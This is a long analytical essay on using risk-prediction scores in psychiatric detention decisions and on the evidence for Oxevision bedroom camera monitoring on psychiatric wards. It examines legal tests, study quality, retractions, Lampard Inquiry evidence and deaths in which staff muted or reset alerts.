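### Support, a longer stay or a detention order

A hospital needs no special legal power to offer support, because the patient can refuse it. In England, informal patients have the same rights as anyone else in hospital and staff need their consent to treat them, according to Nottinghamshire Adults' *Understanding the Mental Health Act 1983*, a practice manual. Other rules cover people who lack capacity. A hospital can therefore reasonably offer support based on a flag that is wrong 64 times in 100, provided that patients who refuse are no worse off for refusing.

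Keeping an informal patient in hospital longer also requires the patient's agreement. If the patient wants to leave, staff can hold them only briefly, under the powers described earlier, unless the full grounds for detention are met. *Determinants of compulsory hospitalisation at admission* (Peters, Schmitz-Buhl and colleagues, 2022) found that 20.6% of 1,773 detention cases in Cologne in 2011 had begun as voluntary stays.

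To keep a detained patient longer, the clinician has to show that the grounds still apply. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025*, once its new grounds are in force, renewing detention for treatment would require all of the following, as well as a mental disorder that makes hospital treatment appropriate:

- serious harm may be caused to the patient or someone else unless the patient receives treatment;
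- the treatment is necessary, given the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm;
- staff cannot provide it unless the patient remains liable to detention;
- appropriate treatment is available.

A forecast that a patient will probably be readmitted within six months establishes none of these. Many people with a relapsing illness are likely to return at some point, and if that were enough reason to keep them in hospital, some would never be discharged.

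The legal requirements are most demanding for a new detention order. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *MH Bill updated Keeling Schedule* (2026) sets out the new wording for admission for assessment, which makes detention depend on whether serious harm may be caused "unless the patient is so detained". During the committee debate, the Opposition called this a "much more structured and risk-based framework", according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Bill [Lords] (Third sitting) Debate* (2025). Hospitals might take that as encouragement to use risk scores. But two doctors must still make the recommendations, so a score could only be something they consider.

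In Pennsylvania, an emergency doctor can hold someone for up to five days if the person poses a clear and present danger because of mental illness. A longer stay needs a court's approval. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, doctors asked for an extension in about half of these holds, and court officials granted 73% of the requests. A risk score could be used in deciding on either the initial hold or the extension.

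### Why a percentage is weak evidence about one patient

Suppose a doctor tells a tribunal that the Danish model flagged a patient. Of every 100 patients flagged in the same way, 36 would later be detained, but the flag does not show whether this patient is one of them. To judge that, the doctor needs facts about the patient, such as whether they have stopped taking medication, what they said last night and who is at home.

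All expert opinion relies to some extent on generalisation, including a psychiatrist's memory of similar patients. A flag can therefore be a good reason to assess a patient more closely, since only 4.6% of discharges in the Danish test led to involuntary admission, but it is a poor reason to cut the assessment short.

The Danish score also predicts detention rather than serious harm, and either can happen without the other. Its forecast period of 180 days is too long for an English assessment order, which lasts at most 28 days.

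The word "unless" in the new test creates a further difficulty because it requires comparing what would happen if the hospital detained the patient with what would happen if it did not. An ordinary risk model estimates only what will happen under whatever care similar patients received, so it can rate a patient as very high risk even if they would be no safer in hospital.

Ross, Bossarte, Dobscha and colleagues (2023) tried to compare outcomes with and without hospital admission, using 196,610 emergency or urgent care visits by American veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent suicide attempt. Over the next year, 11.9% of those admitted attempted suicide, compared with an estimated 12.0% without admission. The results varied widely between patients. For veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission was associated with a risk 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower. Across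 the whole group, it was associated with lower risk for 28.1% of patients and higher risk for 24.0%.

The researchers estimated that admitting only the patients whom the model expected to benefit could reduce suicide attempts by 16% and admissions by 13%. Predicting who would benefit from admission comes much closer to the legal question than a risk score does. However, doctors had not admitted patients at random, and they may have acted on observations missing from the records. HMP Global Learning Network lists this possible confounding among the study's limitations, along with its restriction to one health system. A hospital would need a randomised trial before using such a model to refuse or impose admission.

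### Past detentions as a guide to who needed detaining

A model trained on past detentions learns from decisions that depended partly on which doctor assessed the person. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied first-time assessments by 424 emergency doctors in Allegheny County. One doctor detained 11% of the people they assessed, and 46 doctors detained everyone. Some of this variation is due to chance, since the doctors averaged only 39 assessments each, and some reflects differences between hospitals. Even after allowing for hospital and shift, the standard deviation of doctors' detention rates was about 10 percentage points.

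The researchers used this variation to estimate the effects of detention. Patients generally saw whichever doctor was free next, so those who saw a strict doctor should have resembled those who saw a lenient one during the same shifts. Differences in what happened to the two groups afterwards can then be attributed to detention. The estimates apply to people whom some doctors would have detained and others would have released.

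In the three months after assessment, detention raised these people's chance of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3%, and their chance of dying by suicide or overdose by 1.0 point, from a base of 1.1%. It also reduced their earnings by about $1,100 in the following quarter. The researchers suggest that lost work and housing explain part of the harm.

deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts that patients really reached doctors at random, and that doctors affected the outcomes only by deciding whether to detain. The researchers had tried to limit the first problem by excluding repeat assessments, because hospitals sometimes send a returning patient to the same doctor. On the second, they note that a different team treats patients on the ward, but they accept that nobody can test the assumption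 directly. A strict doctor might, for example, also be worse at arranging help for the people they release. The results also come from a county that detained 78% of the people assessed, and they do not apply to those whom every doctor would have detained.

Even if the estimated harm is too high, the records are a poor standard of need. They also include detentions that mainly protected the hospital. The review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes institutions that use risk assessment to manage their own liability and admit people who may not clearly benefit. Practice changes over time as well. In *Five-year trends in psychiatric inpatient care*, the odds that an admission was involuntary rose by about 40% a year after adjusting for diagnosis, age and sex. Patients may have become more ill in ways these factors miss, but the threshold for detention may also have fallen.

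Detention also affects later risk scores. *The development of early warning scores or alerting systems*, a review of models that predict adverse events in psychiatric patients, lists admission status (voluntary or involuntary) among the common predictors. If a cautious doctor detains someone once, that person may therefore look riskier at the next assessment. The Danish researchers' two-year exclusion only partly prevents this, because detention during a stay that began voluntarily remained one of their leading predictors. If hospitals detain a group too readily, as they may do with Black patients in England, that group's scores would reflect those detentions.

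### Whether a model is better than an unspoken guess

Supporters of prediction can reply that, without a model, a person's liberty in Allegheny County depended partly on which doctor was on shift, and nobody could examine the forecasts that 424 doctors made in their heads. A model would give the same record the same score every time, and a hospital could count its mistakes. In the pooled studies described earlier, formulas also predicted slightly better than experts.

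This is a serious argument, but it is weaker for models of detention. The pooled studies tested forecasts of health and behaviour, while the Danish model predicts a decision by clinicians. If such a model guided detention, it would repeat the average of past doctors' decisions. Detention would then depend somewhat less on which doctor was on duty, but any mistakes the past doctors had in common would remain.

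A doctor's forecast is also easier to question than the objection suggests. Doctors have to put their reasons in writing, and a patient's lawyer can ask why they thought harm was likely and what would have changed their mind. The answers may be rationalisations, but they are about this patient, who can dispute them.

Hospitals could use statistics to review doctors' detention decisions. If one doctor detains 95% of the people they assess and a colleague on the same shifts detains 60%, the hospital should find out why. Group statistics are good evidence here because the question is about a group of decisions.

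### Contesting a score at a tribunal

In England, a detained patient can ask an independent tribunal to end the detention. The hospital has to show that the legal grounds are met at the time of the hearing, so a risk score from several weeks earlier is weak evidence even if it was accurate then. In its *Briefing for IMHA Services*, the law firm GT Stewart tells the independent advocates who help detained patients to challenge detentions based on outdated or insufficient risk assessments. The firm expects tribunals to examine risk evidence more closely under the new test, according to its *Briefing for Forensic Social Workers*.

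To challenge a score, a patient would first have to know that it existed and that a doctor had seen it before recommending detention. The patient or their lawyer would then need to know:

- what outcome the model predicts, and over what period;
- what information about the patient went into it, so that they can correct errors;
- how many flags at that threshold are correct, at this hospital and for patients like them;
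- which details raised the score, and whether the doctor would have reached the same conclusion without it.

The hospital may be unable to explain which details raised the score. Some of the Danish model's inputs are strings of numbers that summarise whole notes, and Perfalk and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot readily interpret them. They also found it hard to explain some of the single words that affected predictions in a simpler version of the model, such as "Thursday". A patient detained for assessment has only 14 days to apply, and the hearing normally starts within a week of the application. Few lawyers could find a statistician that quickly, so the hospital would need to have the model's accuracy figures ready in advance.

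No published ruling seems to address the use of a machine-learning score to detain someone under ordinary mental health law, but American courts have considered older tools in related cases. In 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court accepted statistical risk instruments as evidence in proceedings to detain people as sexually violent after their prison sentences. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial score predicting reoffending at sentencing, although the company kept its formula secret. The court ruled that the score could not be the deciding factor and required a written warning that such scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

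An English tribunal could take a similar approach without any new law. It could ask the doctor to set the score aside and explain, from what staff have seen and heard, why this patient needs to be in hospital today. If the doctor had no convincing answer, the tribunal would have to end the detention.

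## Whether bedroom monitoring reduces harm

Hospitals that install bedroom cameras have usually recorded fewer assaults, falls and incidents of self-harm afterwards. But nobody has run a randomised trial of Oxevision on psychiatric wards, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the cameras caused. Most of the studies are small, and the company that makes the system took part in many of them.

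### What hospitals recorded after installing cameras

Oxehealth's *Oxevision Evidence*, a page of results for potential customers, credits the system with 44% less self-harm in bedrooms, 48% fewer falls in bedrooms and 37% fewer assaults. All three figures appear to come from one English trust, Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership, which carried out these studies:

| Monitored wards | Comparison | Main result |
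|---|---|---|
| One men's psychiatric intensive care unit, 12 bedrooms | Same ward, 12 months before and 12 after | Fewer assaults, and less emergency sedation after assaults |
| Two dementia wards, cameras in 12 of 24 bedrooms | Same wards, 12 months before and 22 after | 48% fewer night-time falls in bedrooms |
| Two acute wards, 42 beds | Same wards before and after, plus two wards without cameras | 44% less self-harm in bedrooms, relative to the other two wards |

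The 2022 intensive care study by Ndebele and colleagues had data on only 31 patients. Two of the researchers worked for Oxehealth, and another person from the company helped compile and analyse the data. The fall in assaults inside bedrooms was small enough to be due to chance, but the fall across the whole ward was clearer. Bedroom cameras might reduce assaults elsewhere, for example by freeing staff to spend time in the day room, but some other change on the ward could also explain the fall.

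The dementia study found fewer visits to emergency departments as well as fewer falls. Oxehealth's summary also reports a drop in moderately serious falls, but a footnote shows there were seven before the cameras and one after, too few for a statistical test.

Oxehealth also wrote a report on 10 wards of a London trust, which CNWL (2023) published. Assaults and falls had dropped, but Oxehealth acknowledged that the trust was running other projects to reduce both. North East London, the trust that has since removed the system from most of its wards, found insufficient evidence in its 2025 review that the system had met its intended outcomes, according to the Lampard Inquiry.

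An earlier study, *Introducing artificial intelligence in acute psychiatric inpatient care* (Barrera and colleagues, 2020), tested whether staff on an Oxford men's ward could safely do night-time checks through the camera. Staff made 17,299 checks over about 755 patient-nights, with no reported adverse events. That is only about two inpatient-years. The pooled suicide rate given earlier implies about 0.003 suicides in that time, so the study provides almost no evidence about the risk of missing one.

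### Why incidents can fall without the cameras causing it

Suppose a hospital records 100 incidents on its monitored wards in the year before it installs cameras and 70 in the year after. If the incidents are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the second year's count to the first's runs from about 0.52 to 0.95. Because the interval excludes 1, which would mean no change, the hospital could truthfully report a statistically significant 30% reduction.

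Now suppose the hospital also has comparison wards without cameras, where incidents fell from 100 to 85 over the same period. Something else, such as a new staff rota, may have reduced incidents everywhere. The effect to credit to the cameras is then 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or 0.82, which is an 18% reduction. All four counts contribute to the uncertainty:

standard error of the logarithm of the ratio = √(1/100 + 1/70 + 1/100 + 1/85) ≈ 0.21

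The 95% interval is roughly 0.54 to 1.25. The cameras could have prevented nearly half of the incidents or increased them by a quarter.

Even that interval is too narrow, because incidents on wards are not independent. One patient may self-harm ten times in a month and then go home. If incidents came in batches of four from the same patient, the standard error would double and the interval would run from about 0.36 to 1.9. Incidents also cluster by ward, since a new manager or a run of agency staff affects every patient there. If only one or two wards have cameras, nobody can separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of whatever else was different about those wards that year.

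Regression to the mean can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. Suppose a ward averages 80 incidents a year but had 100 last year, partly through bad luck, and worried managers install cameras. The ward would probably have about 80 incidents the next year even without them, so the cameras would appear to have cut incidents by 20%. Comparison wards correct for this only if they had an equally bad year.

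Cameras can also change what staff record. Suppose that 100 incidents happen in a year and staff record 70 of them. After the cameras arrive, only 80 happen, but the alerts help staff notice and record 72. The records then show a slight increase although the system prevented a fifth of the incidents. Records could also overstate the benefit if staff stop filling in forms for incidents that they interrupt early. Incident forms alone do not show which way the error goes.

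### The 44% reduction in self-harm

The most cited result comes from *Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* (Ndebele, Wright and colleagues, 2023), which compared two acute wards with cameras to two without. Bedroom self-harm fell by 22% on the monitored wards, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval included an increase. The reduction was 44% relative to the unmonitored wards because self-harm rose there. The two percentages imply a rise of about 40%, which the researchers did not explain.

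Stop Oxevision criticised the 44% figure as misleading, and an editorial by Chua and colleagues argued that it "exaggerates the apparent effect". The researchers behind the 2024 systematic review described below had made the same criticism. In a 2025 correction, Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues credited the argument to Stop Oxevision.

I think the critics are right to distrust the 44%, but the 22% is not the true effect either. Comparison wards are meant to show what would have happened without the cameras. Christl Donnelly, a statistician at Oxford, told the Lampard Inquiry in July 2026 that a 22% fall would be more impressive if self-harm had risen in many unmonitored wards. But there were only two comparison wards, so the rise in them could easily be chance. The same pattern would also appear if the monitored wards had started with a bad year and the others with a good one.

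A few patients could have produced the whole change. An economic model that used the study's results before publication implies about 140 incidents a year on the two monitored wards, so a 22% reduction is about 30 incidents. A patient who self-harmed twice a week during a typical 48-day stay would account for 14 of them.

The study also counted self-harm only in bedrooms and their bathrooms. If some patients moved to the garden or a communal area to avoid the camera, as Stop Oxevision says some have done, the result would not include harm there. On the other hand, about a third of the women and a quarter of the men had not consented, so the system stayed off in their rooms. If the system works, this would have made the measured effect smaller than the effect on the patients it covered.

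### Pooling results from several trusts

Combining small studies should reduce the effect of chance. In 2023 Kekic and colleagues reported on five studies, each at a different trust. They combined the four that had comparison wards and found an average reduction in bedroom self-harm of about 39%. The journal later retracted the paper because some of the researchers worked for Oxehealth and had not declared this as a conflict of interest. They had listed the company as their employer, but the journal hides employers from its reviewers. The retraction did not concern the calculations, and Kekic disagreed with it.

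The paper also had statistical problems. A critique on The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, objected that it combined dissimilar wards and didn't report how severe the self-harm was. The researchers themselves had noted that self-harm rates varied widely between patients, particularly on one comparison ward.

Kekic and colleagues published an expanded version in 2026, using incident reports from six trusts on self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and emergency sedation. They called the association with fewer incidents "promising" and said that better-controlled studies were needed. Stop Oxevision links to a critique that, according to its title, says the meta-analysis found no statistically significant association for four of the five measures.

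Part of the difficulty is that the researchers combined the trusts' results with a method that assumes the system has the same true effect everywhere and that results differ only by chance. If incidents halved at one trust and did not change at another, and both results were precise, the method would give an average reduction of about 29% with a narrow confidence interval, although neither trust had that reduction and a third could not expect it. A random-effects method, which lets the true effect differ between trusts, would give a much wider interval and could make a significant result non-significant.

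Donnelly and her colleague Maria Christodoulou told the inquiry that the 2026 paper included no formal test of how much the trusts differed, although it gave the figures for each trust and ward. Christodoulou also pointed out that pooling does not remove a bias that the original studies share. If most of the wards installed cameras after a bad year, the results from all six trusts would overstate the benefit.

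### Whether the system saves money

*Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system* (Malcolm and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Economics*, 2022) estimated that the system saves £272 per patient on acute wards and £4,591 on dementia wards, or about £22 million and £63 million a year across England. Oxehealth paid the consultancy that built the model and wrote the paper.

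The model assigns costs to the results of the Coventry studies. On acute wards, most of the saving comes from a 20% reduction in one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with one patient. The 95% interval for that figure runs from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase. When the researchers left this reduction out of the model, the saving disappeared. They reported this but still concluded that the system saves money on acute wards.

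The model also counts freed staff time as a saving, but an hour less of observation saves cash only if the ward would otherwise have paid an extra person. Counting only the cash saved on one-to-one observation, an acute ward would need a 33% reduction to cover the cost of the system, but the model assumes only 20%. A trust that bought the cameras to cut its bills on acute wards would therefore probably lose money, even if the model were correct.

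On dementia wards the model relies on a 71% reduction in one-to-one hours. The trust changed its observation policy during the study that produced this figure, so the study's researchers declined to analyse the reduction further. According to a footnote in Oxehealth's summary, apparently about the same figure, a p value could not be calculated because patient identifiers were not available. Malcolm and colleagues nevertheless described all the dementia results as statistically significant, and so did not test how the model's results change without the 71% figure.

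An earlier model of intensive care wards by the same group has the same weakness. Its estimated saving of about £72,000 per ward per year drops to £1,140 without one-to-one observation. A third economic paper, by Buckley and colleagues, used data from five trusts, but the journal retracted it on 15 July 2026. The editors objected to inconsistent data sources, poorly justified assumptions and the researchers' lack of access to all the clinical data. All the researchers agreed to the retraction. Oxevision had been jointly involved in the decision to publish.

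Wards can also cut observation in other ways. *Reducing and Improving Patient Observations in a London Psychiatric Ward* (Diaz, Sesay and Coltman, 2026) describes an acute ward that reduced its high-level observations from 18 a week to nine. Staff discussed observation decisions together in short meetings, assessed new patients instead of observing them automatically, and worked on how they talked to patients. Violence did not increase, and spending on temporary staff fell to zero in one month. This was also a before-and-after study of a single ward, so it could mislead in the same ways. But it does show that observation can fall sharply for reasons other than cameras.

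### What independent reviewers concluded

In *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of surveillance on psychiatric wards, including CCTV, body-worn cameras and tracking devices. They rated half of the studies as low quality and found insufficient evidence that the technologies improve safety or reduce costs. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate.

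Nine of the 32 studies (28.1%) declared a conflict of interest. The proportion was much higher for bedroom cameras, where eight of the nine studies of vision-based monitoring declared one. The reviewers rated all eight as low quality. The ninth, which they rated as high quality, was an interview study and could not measure whether harm had fallen.

The regulator's review reached similar conclusions. For CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), the consultancy SQW read 68 documents and carried out 11 interviews. It found limited evidence on self-harm, most of it from the 44% study. One trust had reported 26% less restraint on four intensive care wards. Some people with experience of the system told SQW they thought it could increase the risk of self-harm or change how patients harmed themselves. Much of the material came from people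 who already had a position for or against the cameras. The CQC published the review in August 2025 but had received the findings in March 2024, so the review does not cover later papers and retractions.

The Lampard Inquiry asked Donnelly and Christodoulou to assess 45 papers, and they gave evidence on 23 July 2026. They concluded that the research offers "only limited and cautious support" for using the system on mental health wards. They found low to moderate support for the claim that it may contribute to some improvements in safety. A barrister for bereaved families suggested that no evidence of clinical effectiveness deserved even moderate weight. Christodoulou agreed, but Donnelly returned to the slightly more favourable wording of their report.

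They were more positive about the system as a measuring device. Its pulse and breathing readings can be comparable with those staff take on wards if the patient keeps still, but tattoos can interfere and the studies covered only a limited range of skin tones. The studies on mental health wards did not report patients' skin colour, a serious omission when Black people are so overrepresented among detained patients. An accurate reading is also useful only if staff do something helpful with it, and these studies did not test that.

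### The company's reply

Fiona Scolding, the barrister for Oxehealth, argued that doctors often adopt treatments on the basis of observational studies. Donnelly agreed that such studies are common and important, particularly for seeing how a product works once hospitals start to use it, but she thought they should complement experiments.

Scolding also suggested that a randomised trial might be unethical, because researchers cannot withhold something they know to be useful. That is a good argument against a trial of a proven treatment, but Donnelly replied that the benefit of bedroom monitoring is still uncertain. If a company's confidence in its product were enough to rule out a trial, it could avoid trials of any product.

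Scolding also said that large studies are harder to run in mental health because it has fewer beds than general medicine, and that companies often pay for research on their own products. Donnelly accepted both points, but said that company-funded research usually has safeguards, such as analysts who do not know which group had the treatment. Christodoulou thought that the lack of large studies might be due more to how researchers design mental health research than to the number of patients.

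The company's defence is strongest on funding. Early studies need funding from somewhere, and the two biostatisticians did not detect a systematic bias in the company-linked papers. But they had few independent papers for comparison, so a bias would have been hard to detect.

### What patients and staff say about the cameras

The best interview study is *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* (Dewa, Broyd and colleagues, 2023). They interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital where every patient is detained. Most found the system acceptable, and patients complained that physical checks disturbed their sleep and affected their mood. But some felt embarrassed or anxious about being watched, and one theme of the interviews was "big brother syndrome". Participants also described a case in which the system failed to detect a patient's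 deterioration before their death.

Some of that acceptance may have depended on a misunderstanding. Staff told the interviewers that they reassured patients the camera was not recording all the time, but it records continuously while the system is on. Porter and Edwards objected that the paper had misrepresented how the system works. In Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026), *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, the researchers replied that they had to report what people told them, and that they had called for better education about the camera. That is a fair defence of the interviews, but the misunderstanding makes them weaker evidence that patients would accept the system if they understood it.

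Oxehealth's own 2022 survey covered 13 wards and "over 75" patients, with between 60 and 78 answering each question. The company left out people who answered "no opinion". If 50 patients agree with a statement, 10 disagree and 15 have no opinion, leaving out the last group raises agreement from 67% to 83%. The survey is also a poor guide to how the most distressed patients felt, since they may be the least likely to fill in a form.

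Other studies are even smaller. One on a women's intensive care unit surveyed 12 patients and six carers after the hospital had used the system in seclusion. The Coventry intensive care study interviewed four members of staff and surveyed eight, and the Oxford study of night checks included 18 staff and 10 relatives. Staff in several studies thought that the system improved safety and let them check on patients with less disturbance. These staff had chosen to work with the system or were required to, and they were not the ones being filmed.

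The consent rates in the 2023 self-harm study may be more informative than any of these surveys, because they record what patients did when staff offered them a choice. Consent was 67% on the women's ward and 76% on the men's, so refusal was common, particularly among the women.

More recently, Sears (2026) reported in *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care* that patients and nurses feared video monitoring would damage trust and privacy and replace human care. Few studies have measured whether this happens. The incident studies do not show whether patients on monitored wards spent less time with staff, so a ward could record less self-harm while its patients became lonelier and more frightened.

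### What trial would settle the question

A good trial would randomise whole wards. Donnelly said that researchers could also randomise individual patients or rooms. But if alerts from half of the rooms draw nurses away from the other half, the patients without cameras get worse care than usual and the cameras look better than they are. Researchers could also give every ward the system eventually, in a random order, which might persuade more trusts to join. Many wards already have cameras, so researchers could randomly choose some of them to switch the system off for a year.

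Suppose a typical ward records 70 incidents of bedroom self-harm a year, and the standard deviation between wards is 40% of the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 40% reduction, which is close to what the company claims, the trial would need about 26 wards. It would need about 115 to detect a 20% reduction. These numbers are rough, and adjusting for each ward's earlier incident rate would lower them. The smaller trial looks quite feasible, since Oxford Health alone has the system on about 25 wards.

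Researchers would have to count self-harm, assaults and falls everywhere on the ward, record how severe each one was, and measure sleep, distress, restraint and time with staff. Where possible, people who do not know which wards had cameras should judge the incidents. The researchers should publish their analysis plan before seeing any data, and Oxehealth should have no say in whether they publish the results.

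The trial would also have to specify whether the cameras add to staff checks or replace some of them at night. If staff keep making all their usual checks, the trial tests whether alerts add any benefit. If the cameras replace some night checks, it tests whether better sleep is worth the loss of contact, and whether staff miss more emergencies. Wards now use the system in both ways, so a trial that mixed them could find no average effect even if one use helped patients and the other harmed them. Dewa and colleagues have suggested a pilot study comparing the system with and without physical checks.

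Even the larger trial could not show whether cameras prevent suicides. With 90% occupancy and an average stay of 48 days, 115 wards of 16 beds would have about 12,600 admissions a year. At the national rate of 5.0 inpatient suicides per 10,000 admissions, the expected number of deaths is about six, some of them away from the ward. Evidence about deaths therefore has to come from investigating each one.

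## Deaths and missed alerts on monitored wards

An alert prevents harm only if somebody reaches the patient in time. The software has to detect a movement or an absence that fits one of its rules, a monitor in the nurses' station or a portable tablet has to sound, and someone has to hear it, take it seriously, and go to the room to help. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works about 77% of the time. At 90% each, it works 59% of the time.

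According to a safety document that the Essex trust issued in April 2025, which counsel read out at the Lampard Inquiry, the vital signs function does not raise alerts for a high or low pulse or breathing rate. If a patient lying still in bed begins to breathe dangerously slowly, staff will find out only by taking a reading or going to look.

### Elise Sebastian and two later deaths

Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died on 19 April 2021. She was a patient at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester, where her ward had started using Oxevision two months earlier. She was supposed to have one-to-one care, with a member of staff present. Her inquest heard that staff had muted the system and left her alone for 28 minutes, BBC News reported.

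Zephan Trent, the Essex trust executive, accepted at the Lampard Inquiry in October 2025 that her death had revealed that staff were muting alerts or turning them down. The system had raised an alarm, but nobody heard it because the volume was off. The ward's tablets were also not working, because of poor wi-fi and, he believed, a software fault. A month after her death, the trust looked into locking the volume at 75%. It found no practical way to do this on the fixed monitors, though staff cannot adjust the volume on the tablets.

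The staff checks had failed before the alert did. A second safeguard is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose staff miss 10% of checks and 10% of alerts. If the misses are unrelated, staff will miss both only 1% of the time. But if a staff shortage causes both kinds of miss, the figure could be nearly 10%, and the alerts would add almost no protection.

Michael Nolan died on 10 July 2022 and Morgan-Rose Hart two days later, both while patients of the same trust. Counsel to the inquiry said staff muting or resetting alarms had come up in the inquests into all three deaths. Trent distinguished between turning the volume down, so that nobody hears an alarm, and resetting an alarm without going to the patient. The trust's written procedure already included an instruction to see the patient first, and counsel had found a similar one in a 2021 version. Trent said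 staff did not follow the procedure, "with tragic consequences". He also accepted that the trust should have supervised the use of the system more closely from the start.

Nina Ali, a partner at Hodge Jones & Allen, the firm that represents Sebastian's family, told the Press Association that there had been "case after case" of people dying needlessly because staff ignored, misunderstood or muted alerts, according to Hits Radio. The inquiry evidence indicates that alerts were muted and reset in these three cases, but whether a faster response would have saved each patient depends on the facts of each death.

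### Sophie Alderman

Sophie Alderman was 27 when she died by suicide on 19 August 2022 at Rochford Hospital in Essex, where Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says there is no clear record that her daughter consented, that the camera risked deepening her distress, and that its alert function failed to protect her. Smith also said no family should have to wonder whether a relative died believing help was coming.

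These claims are a bereaved mother's account, not a coroner's findings. Alderman's inquest was not among the three that counsel listed as involving muted or reset alarms, but this does not contradict Smith, because staff can leave an alert unanswered without muting or resetting it. Trent, speaking for the trust, agreed that it should have anticipated that a camera might trouble some patients and make their condition worse, but he did not say that this had contributed to Alderman's death.

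If the camera did make her more ill, an alert log would not show it, because the log would begin with the final emergency. An alert at that point would be counted as a success for the system.

### Why staff stop responding

Dawn Low worked several shifts on an Essex ward before she knew what Oxevision was. She told the Lampard Inquiry in July 2026 that the noise "was constant" and that she thought her colleagues were ignoring it.

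The trust's own figures make that believable. Ardleigh Ward, an 18-bed acute ward for women, had between 159 and 269 alerts a day in the month covered by a July 2024 usage report, or an average of one every five to nine minutes. One rule raises an alert when a patient has been in the bathroom for more than three minutes, so an ordinary shower will trigger it. Trent said that the trust keeps this rule because bathrooms are a known risk area, and that staff must go to the patient but may check on them by calling out. If staff spent two minutes on each alert, they would spend between five and nine hours a day responding.

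If a ward has 200 alerts a day and one real emergency a week, only 1 alert in 1,400 is for a real emergency. A nurse who ignores any one alert will almost certainly be right, and will become more confident each time. Allowing patients longer in the bathroom before an alert would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings. Because the settings covered the whole ward, a short limit chosen for one high-risk patient would also raise alerts for everyone else.

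Staff on Ardleigh Ward reset between 59% and 86% of each day's alerts within 15 seconds. The trust's procedure allows staff to reset an alert only after assessing the patient in person. Trent pointed out that staff carry tablets around the ward, so they may already be close to the patient or have just checked on them. That must explain some of the quick resets, but it is hard to believe that someone was within 15 seconds of the right room for most alerts every day. Trent accepted that some staff may have reset alerts without going to the patient. The system has no box for staff to confirm that they went in person, so its records don't show whether they did.

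A quick reset shortly before a death is weak evidence about what caused the death. Suppose a ward with 18 patients has 200 alerts a day, spread evenly, and staff reset 70% of them within 15 seconds. At a typical moment, more than a quarter of patients would have had such a reset in the previous hour. Investigators will therefore often find a quick reset before a death, even if it had nothing to do with the emergency. Quick resets are still dangerous, because staff who reset nearly every alert will eventually reset one for a real emergency.

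### Checks made on a screen

The Essex trust's policy requires staff to see patients on "level 2" observation in person at least four times an hour, at unpredictable intervals. Trent told the inquiry that at night a nurse can go to the bedroom door, look in and take a camera reading as extra reassurance. When Lampard pressed him, he said that a reading taken from the nurses' office would not be a complete observation.

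Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant, told the inquiry that she had used the system to carry out level 2 observations. Her only training had been another healthcare assistant showing her how it worked, and she did not recall receiving a copy of the procedure, which banned remote checks.

Usage figures give a rough idea of how often staff looked at patients through the camera. On Ardleigh Ward, staff tried to take vital signs 35,665 times in the month and got a reading 9,413 times. On the busiest day they made 2,219 attempts, or about 123 for each bed. Three quarters of these were between 8 am and 8 pm, although the main argument for the camera is that it lets patients sleep at night.

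At the month's average success rate, that day's attempts would have produced about 32 readings per bed, or slightly more than one an hour. Nurses could have reached that rate either by checking each patient remotely every hour or by visiting each patient every hour and taking a reading at the door. Trent accepted that misuse was a real possibility, but said it could not tell from the figures alone why staff had taken so many readings.

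Daytime use also occurred outside Essex. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a trust in the north of England, says it uses the system for vital signs and alerts at night, but its monthly reports for 2024 showed daytime use too. Elspeth Devanney, its director of nursing and quality, told the inquiry that the data would look different now.

Even an accurate reading can't replace a visit. It shows that a patient is alive and breathing at that moment, but someone about to self-harm may have a normal pulse. A nurse who goes into the room can notice that the patient has been crying, ask why, and stay. Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse who gave expert evidence to the inquiry, said that observations save lives but that "it really does boil down to the quality of them" and to the relationship with the patient.

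### What it takes to make alerts work

Archibald welcomed assistive technology but did not think it saved time. In her experience, a ward has to put Oxevision itself "on observations", which means assigning someone to carry the tablet and respond to each alert. This adds work, though it gives staff some idea of what is happening in bedrooms when they are not there. She said hospitals have to weigh whether they really need that.

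Covering this role at all hours takes 168 staff hours a week, or about four and a half full-time posts before holidays and sickness. Most wards would presumably share it among people who would have to balance the alerts against their other duties. A hospital that buys the system to save staff time, and so assigns no one to the role, gives up the arrangement that Archibald thinks makes the system effective.

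Staff also have to know what the alerts mean. Zoe Bunting, another member of the trust's staff, said she had no training before the pilot on her ward and learned by asking colleagues. Louise Borton told the inquiry that wards relied heavily on temporary staff, which made them very challenging places to work. Training permanent staff once is not enough on such wards. The trust now has two courses, and in one of them a senior colleague uses a checklist to assess whether someone can use the system properly. Archibald recommended face-to-face training that tests competence, a record of each person who accesses the system, and a national minimum standard for responding to alerts.

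### When people do the checking

Wards without cameras also miss emergencies. Brian O'Donnell, who works for the Essex trust and appeared to favour at least some use of Oxevision, said staff sometimes could not physically check every patient in the time allowed. If eight patients on an 18-bed ward each need four checks an hour and the other ten need one each, staff must make 42 checks an hour. At 90 seconds each, these would take one person 63 minutes, so that person would have to rush some checks, miss some, or write some up later.

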